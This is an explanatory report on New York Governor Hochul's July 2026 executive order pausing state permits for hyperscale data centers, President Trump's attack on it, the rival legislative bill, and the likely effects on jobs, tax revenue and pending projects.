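# President Trump's attack on New York's July 2026 data center moratorium

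## What exactly did New York pause?

On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed Executive Order 62 and made New York the first US state to pause large new data centers statewide. The next day President Donald Trump called this "a terrible decision" and told the state to reverse it at once. The dispute has since covered jobs, electricity bills, federal power and competition with China, and much of it depends on the order's scope. The order requires one state agency to put certain environmental permits for very large data centers on hold until another agency finishes a study, which is narrower than the word "ban" suggests.

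### Data centers and megawatts

A data center is a building full of computer servers that store data and run software, from music streaming to chatbots. Randolph (2026) explained in *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold* that nearly all the electricity that reaches the servers ends up as heat. Fans, pumps and chillers use more electricity to remove that heat, and some cooling systems evaporate a lot of water. Most sites also keep backup diesel generators, which pollute the air when they run.

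Data centers have existed for decades, but AI has made them much bigger. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that use a lot of power and run together, and serving the model to users takes many more. Energy Digital's *Why New York Has Paused New 50MW+ Data Centre Projects* cites a projection by the consultancy Capgemini that AI's share of data centers' power demand will rise from 25% to 60% within three to five years. It also cites an International Energy Agency estimate that AI campuses now under development will need up to 20 times the electricity of a data center that already uses as much as 100,000 homes.

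The usual measure of a data center's size is the power it can draw, in megawatts (MW). One gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, supplies roughly 750,000 homes, according to *New York halts large data center projects in first statewide moratorium*, so 50 MW would supply about 37,500. The exact figure depends on how much power a typical home uses.

New York's order pauses new "hyperscale" data centers, meaning those able to use at least 50 megawatts (MW). The state has more than 130 data centers, by the law firm Foley & Lardner's count, but only four hyperscale ones were operating in July, with applications pending for 39 more, according to Inside Climate News's *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*. The proposals include a 500 MW project in Genesee County, a 300 MW project in Onondaga County and a 138 MW campus at a Cayuga coal plant that could grow to 400 MW, according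 to Bisnow's *Data Center Moratorium On Gov. Hochul's Desk Puts Dozens Of Projects In*.

### Which permits stop

Under the order's main provision, the Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) must hold certain permit applications in abeyance, neither granting nor refusing them, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). The pause covers any discretionary permit to build or expand a data center that uses or can use 50 MW or more.

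The moratorium applies to discretionary permits, which officials may refuse or attach conditions to after weighing the case. Based on an older list of New York State DEC permit programs, a data center might need permits for air pollution, freshwater wetlands, water supply, and discharges into rivers and lakes. DEC still grants ministerial approvals, which go to any applicant who meets set criteria. Davis Polk names two, registrations and coverage under existing general permits for discharges. Hodgson Russ, in *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*, called this a potentially significant path forward for developers. It is unclear how many projects could use it. The environmental law group Earthjustice, in readMedia's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026), warned that even the largest data centers can sometimes avoid state permits, depending on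 where and how developers build them.

The order treats a group of facilities on the same or adjoining sites as a single data center, so splitting a 60 MW project into two adjacent 30 MW buildings should not exempt it from the moratorium. Vague paperwork should not help either, because before DEC accepts an application as complete, it may require the applicant to state in writing whether the project involves a data center (Kosek and Lee, 2026, *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*). Developers can avoid the moratorium by shrinking the whole project below 50 MW, which Davis Polk suggested that clients consider.

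The pause applies to applications that DEC had not determined to be complete before 14 July, and to every new one filed afterwards. An application is complete when it contains what DEC needs to start its formal review, and DEC can still reject the project after that. DLA Piper, in *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), found no exception in the order for projects already under construction. Permits that New York has already issued stay valid, and so do federal ones, according to Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026). It is less clear whether the pause covers renewals. Kosek and Lee see nothing in the order that extends it to them, but told clients with active building sites to check with DEC.

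Facilities used primarily for manufacturing, medical care, education or research are exempt at any size. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that the exemptions include certain university research facilities, quantum computing, biomedical research and Empire AI, a state-backed consortium that gives researchers computing power for AI.

The order doesn't cover local permits. It instructs state agencies that answer to the governor, while towns and cities control zoning and building permits. So a developer can still seek site plan approval or a zoning change, and a project that needs only local approvals can go ahead. Towns can also refuse projects or adopt their own moratoriums, and several have adopted them. Hodgson Russ expects local approvals to be hard to get in the meantime, since nobody knows what the state's study will lead to. Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First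 Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) interprets the order as barring environmental reviews of individual data centers for now. If that reading is right, local approvals could stall too, because state law requires local boards to carry out such reviews. Kosek and Lee, by contrast, say local approvals continue as normal.

### The study that ends the pause

The pause lifts when the Department of Public Service (DPS) submits a final Generic Environmental Impact Statement (GEIS) and a statement of findings. In New York, a GEIS examines a whole class of projects, while an ordinary environmental impact statement examines just one. Agencies then draw on the GEIS when individual projects come up. This one must cover energy demand, water use and quality, air quality, noise, and effects on disadvantaged communities.

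DPS is writing the statement in coordination with DEC and other agencies. The work is part of a case on how large electricity users connect to the grid, which the Public Service Commission, the utility regulator that DPS staffs, had already opened in February 2026. The commission issued a draft scope, a plan of what the study will examine, on 17 September, according to the FingerLakes1.com report *New York data center review will examine utility costs, water and neighborhood* (2026). It took comments on the draft until 4 November, according to NRDC's *Protect New York from Data Center Threats*. The next steps are a final scope, a draft statement, public comment and a hearing, the final statement and the findings.

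Placing the study in a grid case has led to disagreement over its scope. Kosek and Lee read the order as asking DPS to examine what happens when data centers connect to the grid, not to conduct a general inquiry into data centers. Most of the other law firms describe the study as covering the building and running of data centers. The draft scope combines the two, starting from changes to connection and cost rules and then listing effects on groundwater, farmland, wildlife, public health and much else. Earthjustice and 23 other groups told the commission on 4 November that the draft was still mostly about the grid and did not define the roles of DEC and the health department.

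The groups object most sharply to the baseline. An impact statement compares a proposal with "no action", which they say the draft takes to mean that data centers keep coming with no new safeguards. They want the proposal compared with a New York that has no new or expanded data centers. Almost any new rule looks like an improvement over growth without new safeguards, while the groups' baseline would show the harm that remains even with the rules in place.

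On 16 October, State Senator Liz Krueger, Assemblymember Anna Kelles and 54 colleagues also asked for more time, requesting a 120-day comment period and five public hearings. A month later, Earthjustice asked the commission for a second technical conference. It complained in readMedia's *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (2026) that speakers at the first conference, on 28 October, had assumed fossil fuels would power data centers until 2035 to 2040.

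The order sets no fixed deadline for ending the pause, as Foley & Lardner note, although Hochul said on the day she signed it that the pause would stay "in place for up to one year". Davis Polk told clients that incomplete applications would wait for "an indefinite period". Cuddy & Feder's *New York's First in Nation Statewide Large Data Center Moratorium* (2026) calls the pause "open-ended" and adds that generic reviews tend to run long and have no set date for findings. Kosek and Lee write that the final statement is due within 12 months, but they call the one-year figure a target and say that the pause ends with DPS's findings, not on a calendar date. The confusion may come from the order's twelve-month deadline for a DEC report on whether the state's water withdrawal rules need changing.

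To meet Hochul's one-year target, DPS would have to finish the study by mid-July 2027. That looks tight, because in mid-November 2026, four months in, the study's scope was still in dispute. If the critics win a broader study, it will take longer, and permits will stay on hold until it is finished.

### Four projects

For example, if a 60 MW commercial data center needs a DEC air permit and its application still lacked some documents on 14 July, DEC holds the application until DPS submits the final GEIS and findings. The developer can keep working on local approvals, cut the project below 50 MW, or try to redesign it so that it needs no discretionary state permit.

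If DEC had instead declared the same application complete on 13 July, the pause would not apply to it. DEC would review it under the old rules and could grant or refuse the permit. The two cases involve the same building, power demand and neighbors, and differ only in the status of the application.

A 30 MW project can go ahead whether or not its application was complete, because it falls under the threshold. Its developer still has to worry about the Legislature's bill.

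A 60 MW university research facility is exempt even with an incomplete application, as long as research is its primary use. It would be less clear whether the exemption covers a campus that rented much of its capacity to a cloud company.

### The Legislature's bill

Both houses passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on 4 June 2026, at the end of the session. Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reports votes of 102 to 39 in the Assembly and 44 to 16 in the Senate, but TechInformed's *New York may temporarily freeze new large data centers* puts the Senate vote at 43 to 17. An earlier, much harsher Senate bill would have frozen local as well as state permits for at least three years, according to DLA Piper's *New York Proposes Moratorium On Data Center Permits*.

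The version that passed needs the governor's signature, and Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*, reported on 2 December that it was still making its way to Hochul's desk. It differs from the order on most points:

| | Executive Order 62 | The Legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Pause starts at | 50 MW | 20 MW |
| What stops | Discretionary DEC permits | All new DEC approvals, including registrations |
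| What escapes | Applications complete before 14 July | Projects under construction when the bill takes effect; renewals and changes of existing permits |
| How long | Until DPS submits the final GEIS and findings | One year from the day it takes effect |
| Study | GEIS by DPS, no fixed deadline | DEC report within 18 months |
| Renewable power | No required share | Required shares from 2030 |

The bill could stop all four projects. The 30 MW project exceeds its threshold. The bill would also block the 60 MW project with the complete application unless construction has begun, because it bars DEC from issuing the approval however far the application has progressed. DLA Piper describes the research exemptions in the two measures as the same, but the New York State Legislature's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) has a narrower one. It covers research facilities that a public research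 institution owns, operates or controls, so it would apply to a state university's 60 MW center but apparently not to a private university's.

The order is stricter than the bill in one respect. A half-built 60 MW data center that still needs one more discretionary permit, and whose application is incomplete, has to wait under the order but could continue under the bill.

The bill and the order also differ in timing. The bill's pause has a definite end, but its study could arrive six months later, and permitting could resume in between. (Developers would still have to hold a public hearing in the host community at least three months before getting a permit.) The order pauses permits until the study is finished, so the pause has no certain end date.

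The larger difference is that most of the bill is permanent. The Assembly version would require every data center with a peak load of 5 MW or more to get at least a third of its electricity from renewable sources starting in 2030, two-thirds starting in 2035 and 90% starting in 2040. An independent auditor would have to verify this each year. These data centers would also have to generate as much of their power as feasible from renewables on site. Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor's Approval* notes that the bill does not settle whether a company could comply by buying renewable energy credits, which are certificates for green power that someone else generated. If credits count, companies could buy them instead of building new wind and solar farms.

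The bill would also put data centers of 20 MW or more in their own class of electricity and water customers, so that they pay the costs they cause, and would make new ones fund benefits for host communities. It would set wage standards and require American steel for construction at 5 MW and above.

The order directs DPS to form a working group on grid connections and to consider a New York Grid Acceleration Fund, which data centers might pay into for grid improvements. MeriTalk reported that DPS will create the fund, and Hodgson Russ wrote that the order itself establishes it, but Davis Polk, DLA Piper and Thompson Hine all say DPS only has to consider it. The state's economic development agency must also write guidance for towns that negotiate with developers.

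Hochul justified the order mainly on the grounds of costs and resources, saying that data centers threatened to "hike up utility bills, deplete our natural resources, and create uncertainty". The order cites nearly 12 GW of data center requests waiting for a grid connection in May, and sets out the principle that ordinary New Yorkers should not pay for the upgrades that such customers need. The governor's office told the Associated Press that Hochul had not signed the bill because it was complex and needed more work, whereas an order could take effect immediately (Izaguirre, 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first to*). Hochul had earlier said that the matter should be left to municipalities, and was running for re-election in a year when high utility bills were an issue.

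Supporters of the bill thought the order was too weak. Eric Wood of the New York Public Interest Research Group told Inside Climate News that it was "halfway between the billion-dollar tech industry and her constituents". The firm Cuddy & Feder approved of the compromise. It thought the bill, whose obligations begin at 1 MW, would have discouraged investment in all kinds of digital infrastructure, while the order focuses on giant AI facilities and leaves a way for them to be built later.

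## What did Trump say, and how did Hochul and others respond?

Trump attacked the pause in a single Truth Social post early in the afternoon of Wednesday 15 July. News reports quoted different parts of it, which can make it look like several posts. He claimed that Hochul had ended all data center building in New York, that she did it for political reasons, that the jobs and taxes would go to other states, and that China would gain. The first claim is false as he worded it. The second is plausible but leaves a lot out.

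### 14 to 16 July

Hochul's office announced the order early on Tuesday 14 July. *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (King, 2026) quoted the news release by 5:05 AM (all times are Eastern). Hochul signed the order that morning in Brooklyn, alongside State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who sponsored the Legislature's bill. By 11:29 AM, Fortune (2026) had published an Associated Press report, which noted that Trump had already warned states that regulating AI would lead to job losses and help China. So Trump had made two of his four claims before he applied them to New York.

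When China came up in an ABC News interview later on Tuesday, Hochul said, "We're doing it in a smart way," and told other states to follow New York's lead (Leib, 2026, *New York Gov. Kathy Hochul announces moratorium on data centers*). Her response didn't address whether slower construction would help China.

Trump's post was up by 1:12 PM on Wednesday, when a North Dakota radio station published Reuters' *Trump criticizes New York data center moratorium* (2026). At 5:03 PM, Talking Points Memo's *Editors' Blog* (2026) described it as a long post from "earlier this afternoon". If both are right, he posted it between noon and 1:12 PM. Hochul had replied on X by 3:44 PM, when Reisman's *Trump knocks Hochul's data center moratorium* (2026) mentioned her response. She replied again on Thursday 16 July, at a roundtable on data centers at the state Capitol in Albany.

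### What the post contained

Newsquawk's *US President Trump says New York should change data center policy immediately* reproduces the full text of Trump's message. It is one continuous message with his name at the end, and it includes all the passages that news outlets quoted separately. Reuters quoted "Money Machines" and "LIQUID GOLD", while Reisman quoted the accusation that Hochul had "terminated all Data Centers". *Trump criticises New York's data centre ban amid AI boom* (Combs, 2026) includes the line about losing AI to China, but with British spelling and without Trump's capital letters.

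Trump called data centers a driving force for jobs and criticized Hochul. He wrote that companies "are now being sought" in Alabama, Florida, Texas, Arizona and many other states, and that the income would go to "Red States, and some Blue". He said New York should change its policy "IMMEDIATELY" and that the "Radical Left Dumocrats" must not cause the country to lose AI to China and others. He gave no figures for jobs or taxes, cited no law and threatened no penalty.

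Trump also wrote in the post that data centers "must pay for their own Water and Power", with anything left over going to the state and the local community. Hochul told ABC that companies should bring their own power or "pay a premium" to use the grid, and Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026) noted that she and Trump agreed on making companies pay for the energy they use. They mainly disagree over whether a state should stop issuing permits while it writes the rules.

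Two of the four states that Trump named were also less welcoming than he suggested. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, had recently called for a ban on new AI data centers in rural neighborhoods. In August he ordered a pause on approvals, which Trump called "a mistake" (Webb, 2026, *Trump calls Texas' data center crackdown a 'mistake'*). Arizona had just begun a three-year pause on new sales tax exemptions for data centers.

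### Did Hochul "terminate" all data centers?

Hochul paused some state permits for new hyperscale data centers. Smaller projects can go ahead, and existing data centers can keep running. Projects that already have their permits are exempt (Sataua, 2026, *'New York will lead the way'*). Even the applications that the order covers have not been "terminated", because DEC is holding them, not refusing them.

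Trump was closest to the truth about data centers "being built", since a half-built hyperscale project may have to wait for any DEC permit it still needs. It is unclear how many such projects there are, if any.

Some press coverage also overstated the order, which still allows a developer that already has its permits to build a large data center. Sataua wrote that the order was "halting any new development until July 2027". An Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026), opened by stating that no large data centers could be built in the state for up to a year.

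A fairer version of Trump's claim is that a long pause effectively terminates some projects, because developers can take their money elsewhere while they wait. That could happen, depending on the project. One possible example is the 500 MW data center that Stream Data Centers has proposed for an industrial park in Genesee County. WAMC's *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026) reported that the order would probably affect it. The county's economic development agency said only that its lawyers were reviewing the order.

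### Was the motive political?

Trump's second claim has more support. Hochul opposed a statewide pause less than seven weeks before she signed the order. "This is a local decision for municipalities," she told reporters on 28 May, according to *New York's governor doesn't support statewide data center moratorium* (French, 2026). She also said that month that she was "not talking about a flat-out moratorium" and didn't want to be "inhospitable" to a growing industry, as *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (Campbell, 2026) reported in October.

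Hochul attributed the change to the scale of what developers were proposing. She said New York had 30 applications pending and that their size had helped convince her to "step back and let the state take control". In remarks in Grabien's *Kathy Hochul Issues Statewide Moratoriums for Data Centers*, she said a single 50 MW company uses as much power as 50,000 homes, which is a little above the usual estimates. Assemblymember Didi Barrett, who chairs the Assembly's energy committee, made a similar argument at the roundtable. Citing the state's grid operator, she said at least 30 large data centers were in the works and could together use as much power as New York City.

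Most of the demand that Hochul cited in July already existed in May, when she told reporters that siting was a local matter. The law firm Linklaters notes that more than 8 GW of the nearly 12 GW of grid requests cited in the order had joined the queue in 2025. She may have taken time to appreciate the size of the demand, but the requests alone don't explain why she changed her mind when she did.

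The Legislature's vote better explains the timing. Both houses passed their moratorium by wide margins a week after her remarks in late May, and Hochul then had until the end of the year to sign it, veto it or ask for changes. The Washington Examiner's *Hochul to sign one-year ban on data center construction* attributes her reversal to Democratic legislators' strong support for the bill. The order let her act quickly on a popular cause without accepting the bill's permanent requirements.

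Hochul also had an election in November. The Associated Press pointed out that the decision mattered for her race and for the state's close congressional contests, since Democrats were trying to respond to anger about utility bills. Campbell reported that by late October the pause was a centerpiece of her campaign and featured in her advertisements. In an interview for Axios' *Hochul's business-friendly data center plan* (2026), Hochul said that she wasn't designing the policy with politics in mind, though she also said that she wanted Democrats to win.

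However, Hochul's concern about costs predated July. In May she was already promoting rules to make data centers fund their own energy upgrades, French reported, and she said she was looking "intensely" at a statewide approach. State regulators had opened their case on large electricity users in February. Hochul later changed her view of whether the state should stop issuing permits while it worked on the rules.

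Politics probably explains much of the order's timing. It is harder to show that Hochul acted only "for political reasons", because the political pressure came largely from voters' worries about their electricity bills. She could have signed the order to win votes or to hold down those bills.

Hochul's Republican opponent, Nassau County Executive Bruce Blakeman, took a position in July that was close to hers in May. He opposed a statewide moratorium and thought local governments should be free to make deals with technology companies. In an election debate, he attacked her for acting late. If she needed time to work out a policy, he asked, "What have you been doing for the last four years?"

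### Hochul's replies to Trump

Hochul turned Trump's phrase against him in a reply on X, writing that if data centers really are so valuable, New Yorkers "deserve more than scraps", as quoted in The Next Web's *Trump calls New York's data centre pause a 'terrible decision'* (2026). She added that communities "powering AI should share in its success" and that this might be "a novel concept in Washington".

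At the roundtable the next day, Hochul turned to subsidies. She said she disagreed with Trump if he thought that "handing over taxpayer dollars without conditions" and telling companies to come on in was liquid gold (WSKG, *Hochul pushes back as Trump blasts her data center moratorium*, 2026).

Trump hadn't asked New York for subsidies, and he made it a condition in his post that companies pay for their own water and power. Her remark is a better criticism of how states compete for data centers, often with tax breaks. New York offers them too. Hochul said on 14 July that she would propose ending them, but her staff told Axios that she wanted to do this through legislation, so the order leaves them in place.

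Hochul also argued that clear rules would attract companies in the long run. "They'll come back to New York on our terms," she said. "Come back" suggests she expected some to leave first. Her argument depends on the state finishing its rules reasonably soon, because until then developers don't know what the rules will require or when the pause will end.

### Campaigners and politicians

Environmental groups had wanted Hochul to go further. When the Legislature passed its bill in June, Food & Water Watch's state director, Laura Shindell, urged her to sign it immediately, warning in *Gov. Hochul Must Sign One-Year AI/Crypto Data Center Moratorium Passed by Legislature* that dozens of giant projects were trying to speed up construction. After Hochul issued the order instead, the consumer group Public Citizen objected that she had "sidestepped" the stricter bill. Its statement, *New York Governor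 Hochul's Data Center Moratorium Omits Stronger Climate Provisions*, singled out the missing requirement for 90% renewable power by 2040.

Gonzalez, the bill's sponsor, told Axios that she was "really supportive" of the order and had worked on it with the governor's office, because she agreed that the state had to act quickly. Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie said Hochul had assured him that the order didn't mean she planned to veto the bill.

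National figures on the left saw the order as a step towards a nationwide pause. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill for one that would last until Congress passed wide-ranging AI safety legislation. Ocasio-Cortez thanked Hochul and said a moratorium would give lawmakers time to write strong protections. Sanders said that people had dismissed the idea as radical only months earlier (Long and Webb, 2026, *'I wouldn't call it panic'*).

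Trump blamed the "Radical Left", but the disagreement doesn't closely follow party lines. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said a blanket moratorium would "hand AI over to China". Maine's Democratic governor, Janet Mills, had refused to sign her state's moratorium because it would have blocked a data center in a town that had lost its mill. Representative Nancy Mace, a Republican, supported a pause in South Carolina.

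### Technology companies, contractors and unions

Even before Trump posted anything, technology lobbyists were worried, mainly that other states would follow New York. "The real worry in the industry isn't New York specifically, it is the precedent," Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Long and Webb, whose article appeared early Wednesday morning. If a state as large as New York could pause permits, he said, developers had to assume it could happen anywhere. Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that supports new technologies, made the same point to Combs. The investor Bill Ackman repeated the argument about China. The Next Web interpreted Trump's post as a threat to other governors as much as a complaint about Hochul.

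NetChoice, a technology trade association, argued that the pause was unnecessary. Its spokesperson, Amy Bos, said that other states had found "a successful alternative that doesn't halt investment". Critics of the pause also pointed to the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which companies promise to cover the energy costs of their data centers. The pledge is voluntary, but Hochul wants binding requirements.

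Tech:NYC, whose members include Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, was critical at first and then more favorable. On 14 July its president, Julie Samuels, said that "twelve months is far too long" and that the pause would encourage companies to invest elsewhere, though the group also said it appreciated Hochul's approach to energy and community concerns. In October, Samuels told Campbell that the governor had taken "a pretty moderate position", and that the group preferred it to the Legislature's bill. These statements are compatible, since a technology company would probably prefer no pause but would choose the order over a bill that covers smaller sites and adds permanent rules.

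Some of the strongest criticism came from organized labor. Mark McManus, president of the United Association, a union of plumbers and pipefitters, told Inside Climate News that the moratorium "kills good-paying union jobs". His union has campaigned for data center construction, which employs workers in many of its members' trades. Hochul had tried to reassure workers by saying that projects "can include wage standards and labor agreements" and give priority to local hiring. Her wording is weaker than the Legislature's bill, which makes wage standards compulsory.

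The Long Island Contractors' Association hoped the pause would be brief. Its executive director, Marc Herbst, said that "real work disappears for our members", who build the roads, power lines and other infrastructure that data centers need. Few very large data centers had come to New York by July, so most of the work at stake was probably on projects that developers had proposed but not started.

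## Would New York lose jobs and tax revenue?

Trump wrote that other states would get the jobs and income that New York was turning away. That could happen only with projects whose developers give up on New York. The state would lose a few years of construction work, some local revenue and a small number of permanent jobs from each project that left. If the developer waited instead, New York would get most of the work and revenue later. By early December 2026, no developer had clearly left because of the order.

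### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

Data centers employ far more people during construction than afterwards. Stream Data Centers expects its proposed 500 MW project at STAMP, an industrial park in Genesee County, to employ about 1,000 people during construction and 125 once it is running, as Rivers reported in *Stream Data Center at STAMP offers ‘generational revenue’ for Genesee County* (2026). That is one permanent job for every 4 MW. In February Stream hoped to start building in 2026 and finish in 2030. On that schedule, construction would provide about 4,000 person-years of work, slightly more than the permanent staff would do in 30 years.

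The project would create very few permanent jobs for the money invested. In February it was expected to cost $11 billion, or $88 million per permanent job. By July the cost had risen to $19.4 billion, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). That is about $155 million per job if the staffing plan hasn't changed. Louisiana Economic Development, a state agency that recruits companies, advertises 2,025 direct jobs and a peak of 11,750 construction workers from $81.6 billion of data center investment. That is a better ratio, at about $40 million per direct job.

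Spending more on a data center doesn't seem to add many jobs. When three developers competed for the STAMP site in 2025, their proposals ranged from $2.2 billion to $6.32 billion, but each would have created only 100 to 200 jobs, The Batavian reported. The extra money probably goes mostly toward computers, which need few additional staff.

The company behind a 200 MW proposal in Ilion, a village in Herkimer County, says the project will create more than 274 permanent jobs, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026), a public policy research center in Albany. That is more than five times as many jobs per megawatt as at STAMP, but the total covers the whole redevelopment of an old gun factory, including housing and shops.

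The research company Cleanview counts 25 planned data centers in New York with a combined 9,797 MW, according to Commercial Observer's *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses*. By a rough calculation, building all of them would create about 2,450 permanent jobs at STAMP's hiring rate, or about 13,400 at Ilion's. The state has nearly 10 million jobs. Construction would employ about 20,000 people if developers built everything at once, but they would not.

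Supporters of data centers can point to much bigger numbers from Virginia. The state's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission estimates that the industry contributes 74,000 jobs and $9.1 billion in GDP to Virginia each year. The commission's 2024 report attributed most of that to construction, and its total includes jobs at suppliers and at businesses where the workers spend their wages. Virginia keeps its construction jobs because companies keep building data centers there. Cleanview counts 371 in operation and 438 more planned. Plumbers and electricians can find steady work by moving from one site to the next, so the building unions' complaint about the pause is stronger than it would seem from the figures for permanent jobs alone.

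A data center can also take up resources that another employer could have used. New York has spent $100 million on STAMP, an industrial park that has struggled to attract tenants. Investigative Post's *STAMP data center could jack up power bills* (2025) warned that demand for electricity from Stream's proposed data center could make it harder to recruit other businesses. Stream says the data center would use only 90 of the park's 1,250 acres and calls it one of the "best uses of the park". That addresses concerns about land, but electricity will probably limit other employers more than land will.

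### Property tax, sales tax and exemptions

Tax revenue is usually a better argument for hosting a data center than jobs. The owner pays property tax on the land and a very expensive building, while the few staff add little demand for schools and roads.

Some places also tax the computers inside data centers. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, has used the revenue from this tax to pay for services and lower the tax rate on homes. Companies replace their computers every few years, which keeps the value of the taxed equipment high.

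New York towns would gain less from the same building, because the state's property tax covers land and buildings but not movable equipment such as servers. News From The States puts the cost of Hyperion, a data center that Meta is building in Louisiana, at $50 billion, and chips account for roughly $35 billion of that. If Hyperion were in New York, the property tax would not cover most of its value.

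A state can still collect sales tax when a company buys the chips, but many states waive it to attract data centers. Louisiana exempted Hyperion's equipment from state and local sales tax for 20 years. At the combined rate of 9.56%, that saves Meta about $3.3 billion on the chips, according to an estimate in Fortune (2026), and the company would save more each time it replaced them.

The cost of such an exemption is hard to predict because it grows with the project. Meta first announced Hyperion as a $10 billion investment. Property tax can be negotiable too. Vermilion Parish, also in Louisiana, gave up $23.8 billion in property tax for one SpaceX project, News From The States reported.

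The proposed subsidy per job has also grown at STAMP. In February, the project was due to receive $744 million in tax incentives, or about $6 million per permanent job. Genesee County's economic development agency later proposed a $1.4 billion exemption from sales taxes alone, according to ConstructConnect, citing Syracuse.com. That came to more than $11 million per job, because the project's cost had risen but the number of jobs apparently hadn't.

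In return, Stream would pay the county, the town of Alabama and the local school district $285 million over 30 years. That averages $9.5 million a year, which is a lot for a rural area. The county and the state would also split about $18 million a year in sales tax on the project's electricity. Ignoring inflation, the payments and the sales tax would total about $825 million over 30 years, well below the value of the proposed exemption.

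The public could still gain from the deal if Stream would build only with the exemption, because New York would get the $825 million and give up only tax it would never have collected. If Stream would have come anyway, the exemption needlessly gives away more than the project pays back. Outsiders can't easily tell which is true, and developers have an obvious reason to say they need the money.

Local and state governments also have different interests. The county's development agency would earn a fee of about $83 million, which it plans to spend on public water and other business parks, while the state would give up its share of the sales tax. This may help explain why the agency called the Legislature's moratorium an "egregious infringement on our local decision-making rights", as Rivers reported in *State Legislature expected to pass moratorium on new data centers* (2026).

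Eastern Oregon has a longer record with data centers. Amazon started building them in Morrow and Umatilla counties about 15 years ago, and the two counties now have more than 50, according to *Kotek's push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon* (Sierra, 2026). Amazon says it has invested billions of dollars in rural communities. Jim Doherty, a Republican rancher and former Morrow County commissioner, thinks the tax breaks cancel out much of the benefit. He argued that a company that pays 10 cents on the dollar and then gives away another 10 is not engaged in philanthropy. The current chair of the county commission wants counties to keep the right to decide. Oregon has paused state tax breaks for data centers this year.

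If the Legislature approves Hochul's plan to repeal New York's sales tax exemptions for data centers, each new project will be worth much more to the state, but fewer may come. It isn't clear whether the repeal would cover exemptions that local development agencies grant, like the one at STAMP.

### What has happened to New York's projects

Estimates of what the pause put at risk vary widely. Hochul spoke of 30 pending applications, and Cleanview counts 25 planned projects totaling almost 10 GW. DC Byte's *What New York’s Data Center Moratorium Means for the Wider US Market* (2026) counts just over 2 GW in the "committed and early-stage phases". The totals probably differ because some include more speculative proposals.

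The best-known figure, $10 billion of halted development, comes from Bisnow and predates the order. CRE Daily's *New York Data Center Moratorium Threatens $10B Pipeline* used it for everything planned in the state when the Legislature passed its bill in June, when only one project was under construction. In July, CRE Daily's *New York Halts $10B Data Center Pipeline With Yearlong Ban* used the same figure for projects stalled by the order. The figure looks too low as a total, since STAMP alone would cost $19.4 billion. But it would be too high as an estimate of New York's loss, because the projects are only on hold and much of the money would probably be spent on computers from outside the state.

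Many of the projects would probably have failed even without the order. Of eight recent proposals in New York, three collapsed after local opposition and only one had won approval, according to the Uptime Institute (2026), which advises data center operators. One of the three was a 1 GW campus in East Fishkill, where the town board had imposed its own three-year moratorium. A $2 billion, 300 MW proposal in the town of Tonawanda, near Buffalo, was already on hold in early June. The Rockefeller Institute attributed the delay to a backlog at the New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), which runs the state's grid.

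At least one large developer is still building in New York. TeraWulf, a former bitcoin mining company that now leases space for AI computing, had 102 MW running at its Lake Mariner campus in August and another 336 MW under construction, according to TeraWulf (2026). Its chief executive said the order wouldn't disrupt work there or at its other New York site, as The Block reported in *TeraWulf’s HPC leasing revenue jumps 52%, widening lead over bitcoin mining* (2026).

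Other projects are still planned but may have to wait. In September the town board in Massena, near the Canadian border, voted 3-2 against a six-month local moratorium that would have restricted a proposed 635 MW data center, according to New York Almanack's *Officials Clear Path for Controversial Massena Data Center* (2026). The plans include 316 diesel generators, which would probably need a state air permit. In Niagara Falls, Blockfusion plans to start with 25 MW, which is below the threshold, but DC Byte expects the pause to apply to the project because the full campus would exceed 50 MW.

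The clearest sign of delay is at STAMP, though even there the order may not be the cause. Plug Power, a hydrogen company that owns the land, is selling it to Stream for $142 million. The companies have postponed the final deadline for the sale to 31 March 2027 because of regulatory issues, according to WSKG's *Plug Power sells land to Stream Data Centers* (2026). Plug announced the change on 13 July, the day before Hochul signed the order, although its chief executive was already arguing against the moratorium. Stream has committed more than $21 million to the deal, which gives it a reason to stay. Stream was still pursuing the project on 4 December, according to Compute Forecast's *New York Banned Data Centers—Except This Massive Project*.

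Five months is a short time to look for losses. Developers rarely announce that they have ruled out a state, and counts of cancelled projects don't include companies that never applied in New York. Brent Gilfedder, a partner at the law firm King & Spalding, told Commercial Observer that a company hoping to start construction within two to three years had little reason to choose New York. He also expected some developers to shrink their plans to 30, 40 or 49 MW. These smaller projects would keep some of the work in the state.

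### Can developers simply go elsewhere?

Some companies can build elsewhere, especially if their data centers don't need to be near New York City. Companies can train AI models almost anywhere with enough electricity, but banks and other customers often want computers nearby for speed. DC Byte expects companies that need access to New York's customers to stay through a one-year pause. It thinks early-stage projects without such ties could move or be cancelled.

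Singapore's experience suggests that New York could lose investment to nearby states. Singapore stopped approving new data centers for three years starting in 2019, and during that time investment went to Johor in Malaysia and Batam in Indonesia instead, according to DC Byte. Both are close enough for companies to serve Singapore from there, and parts of New Jersey, Connecticut and Pennsylvania are similarly close to New York City. However, New York's pause might last only one year.

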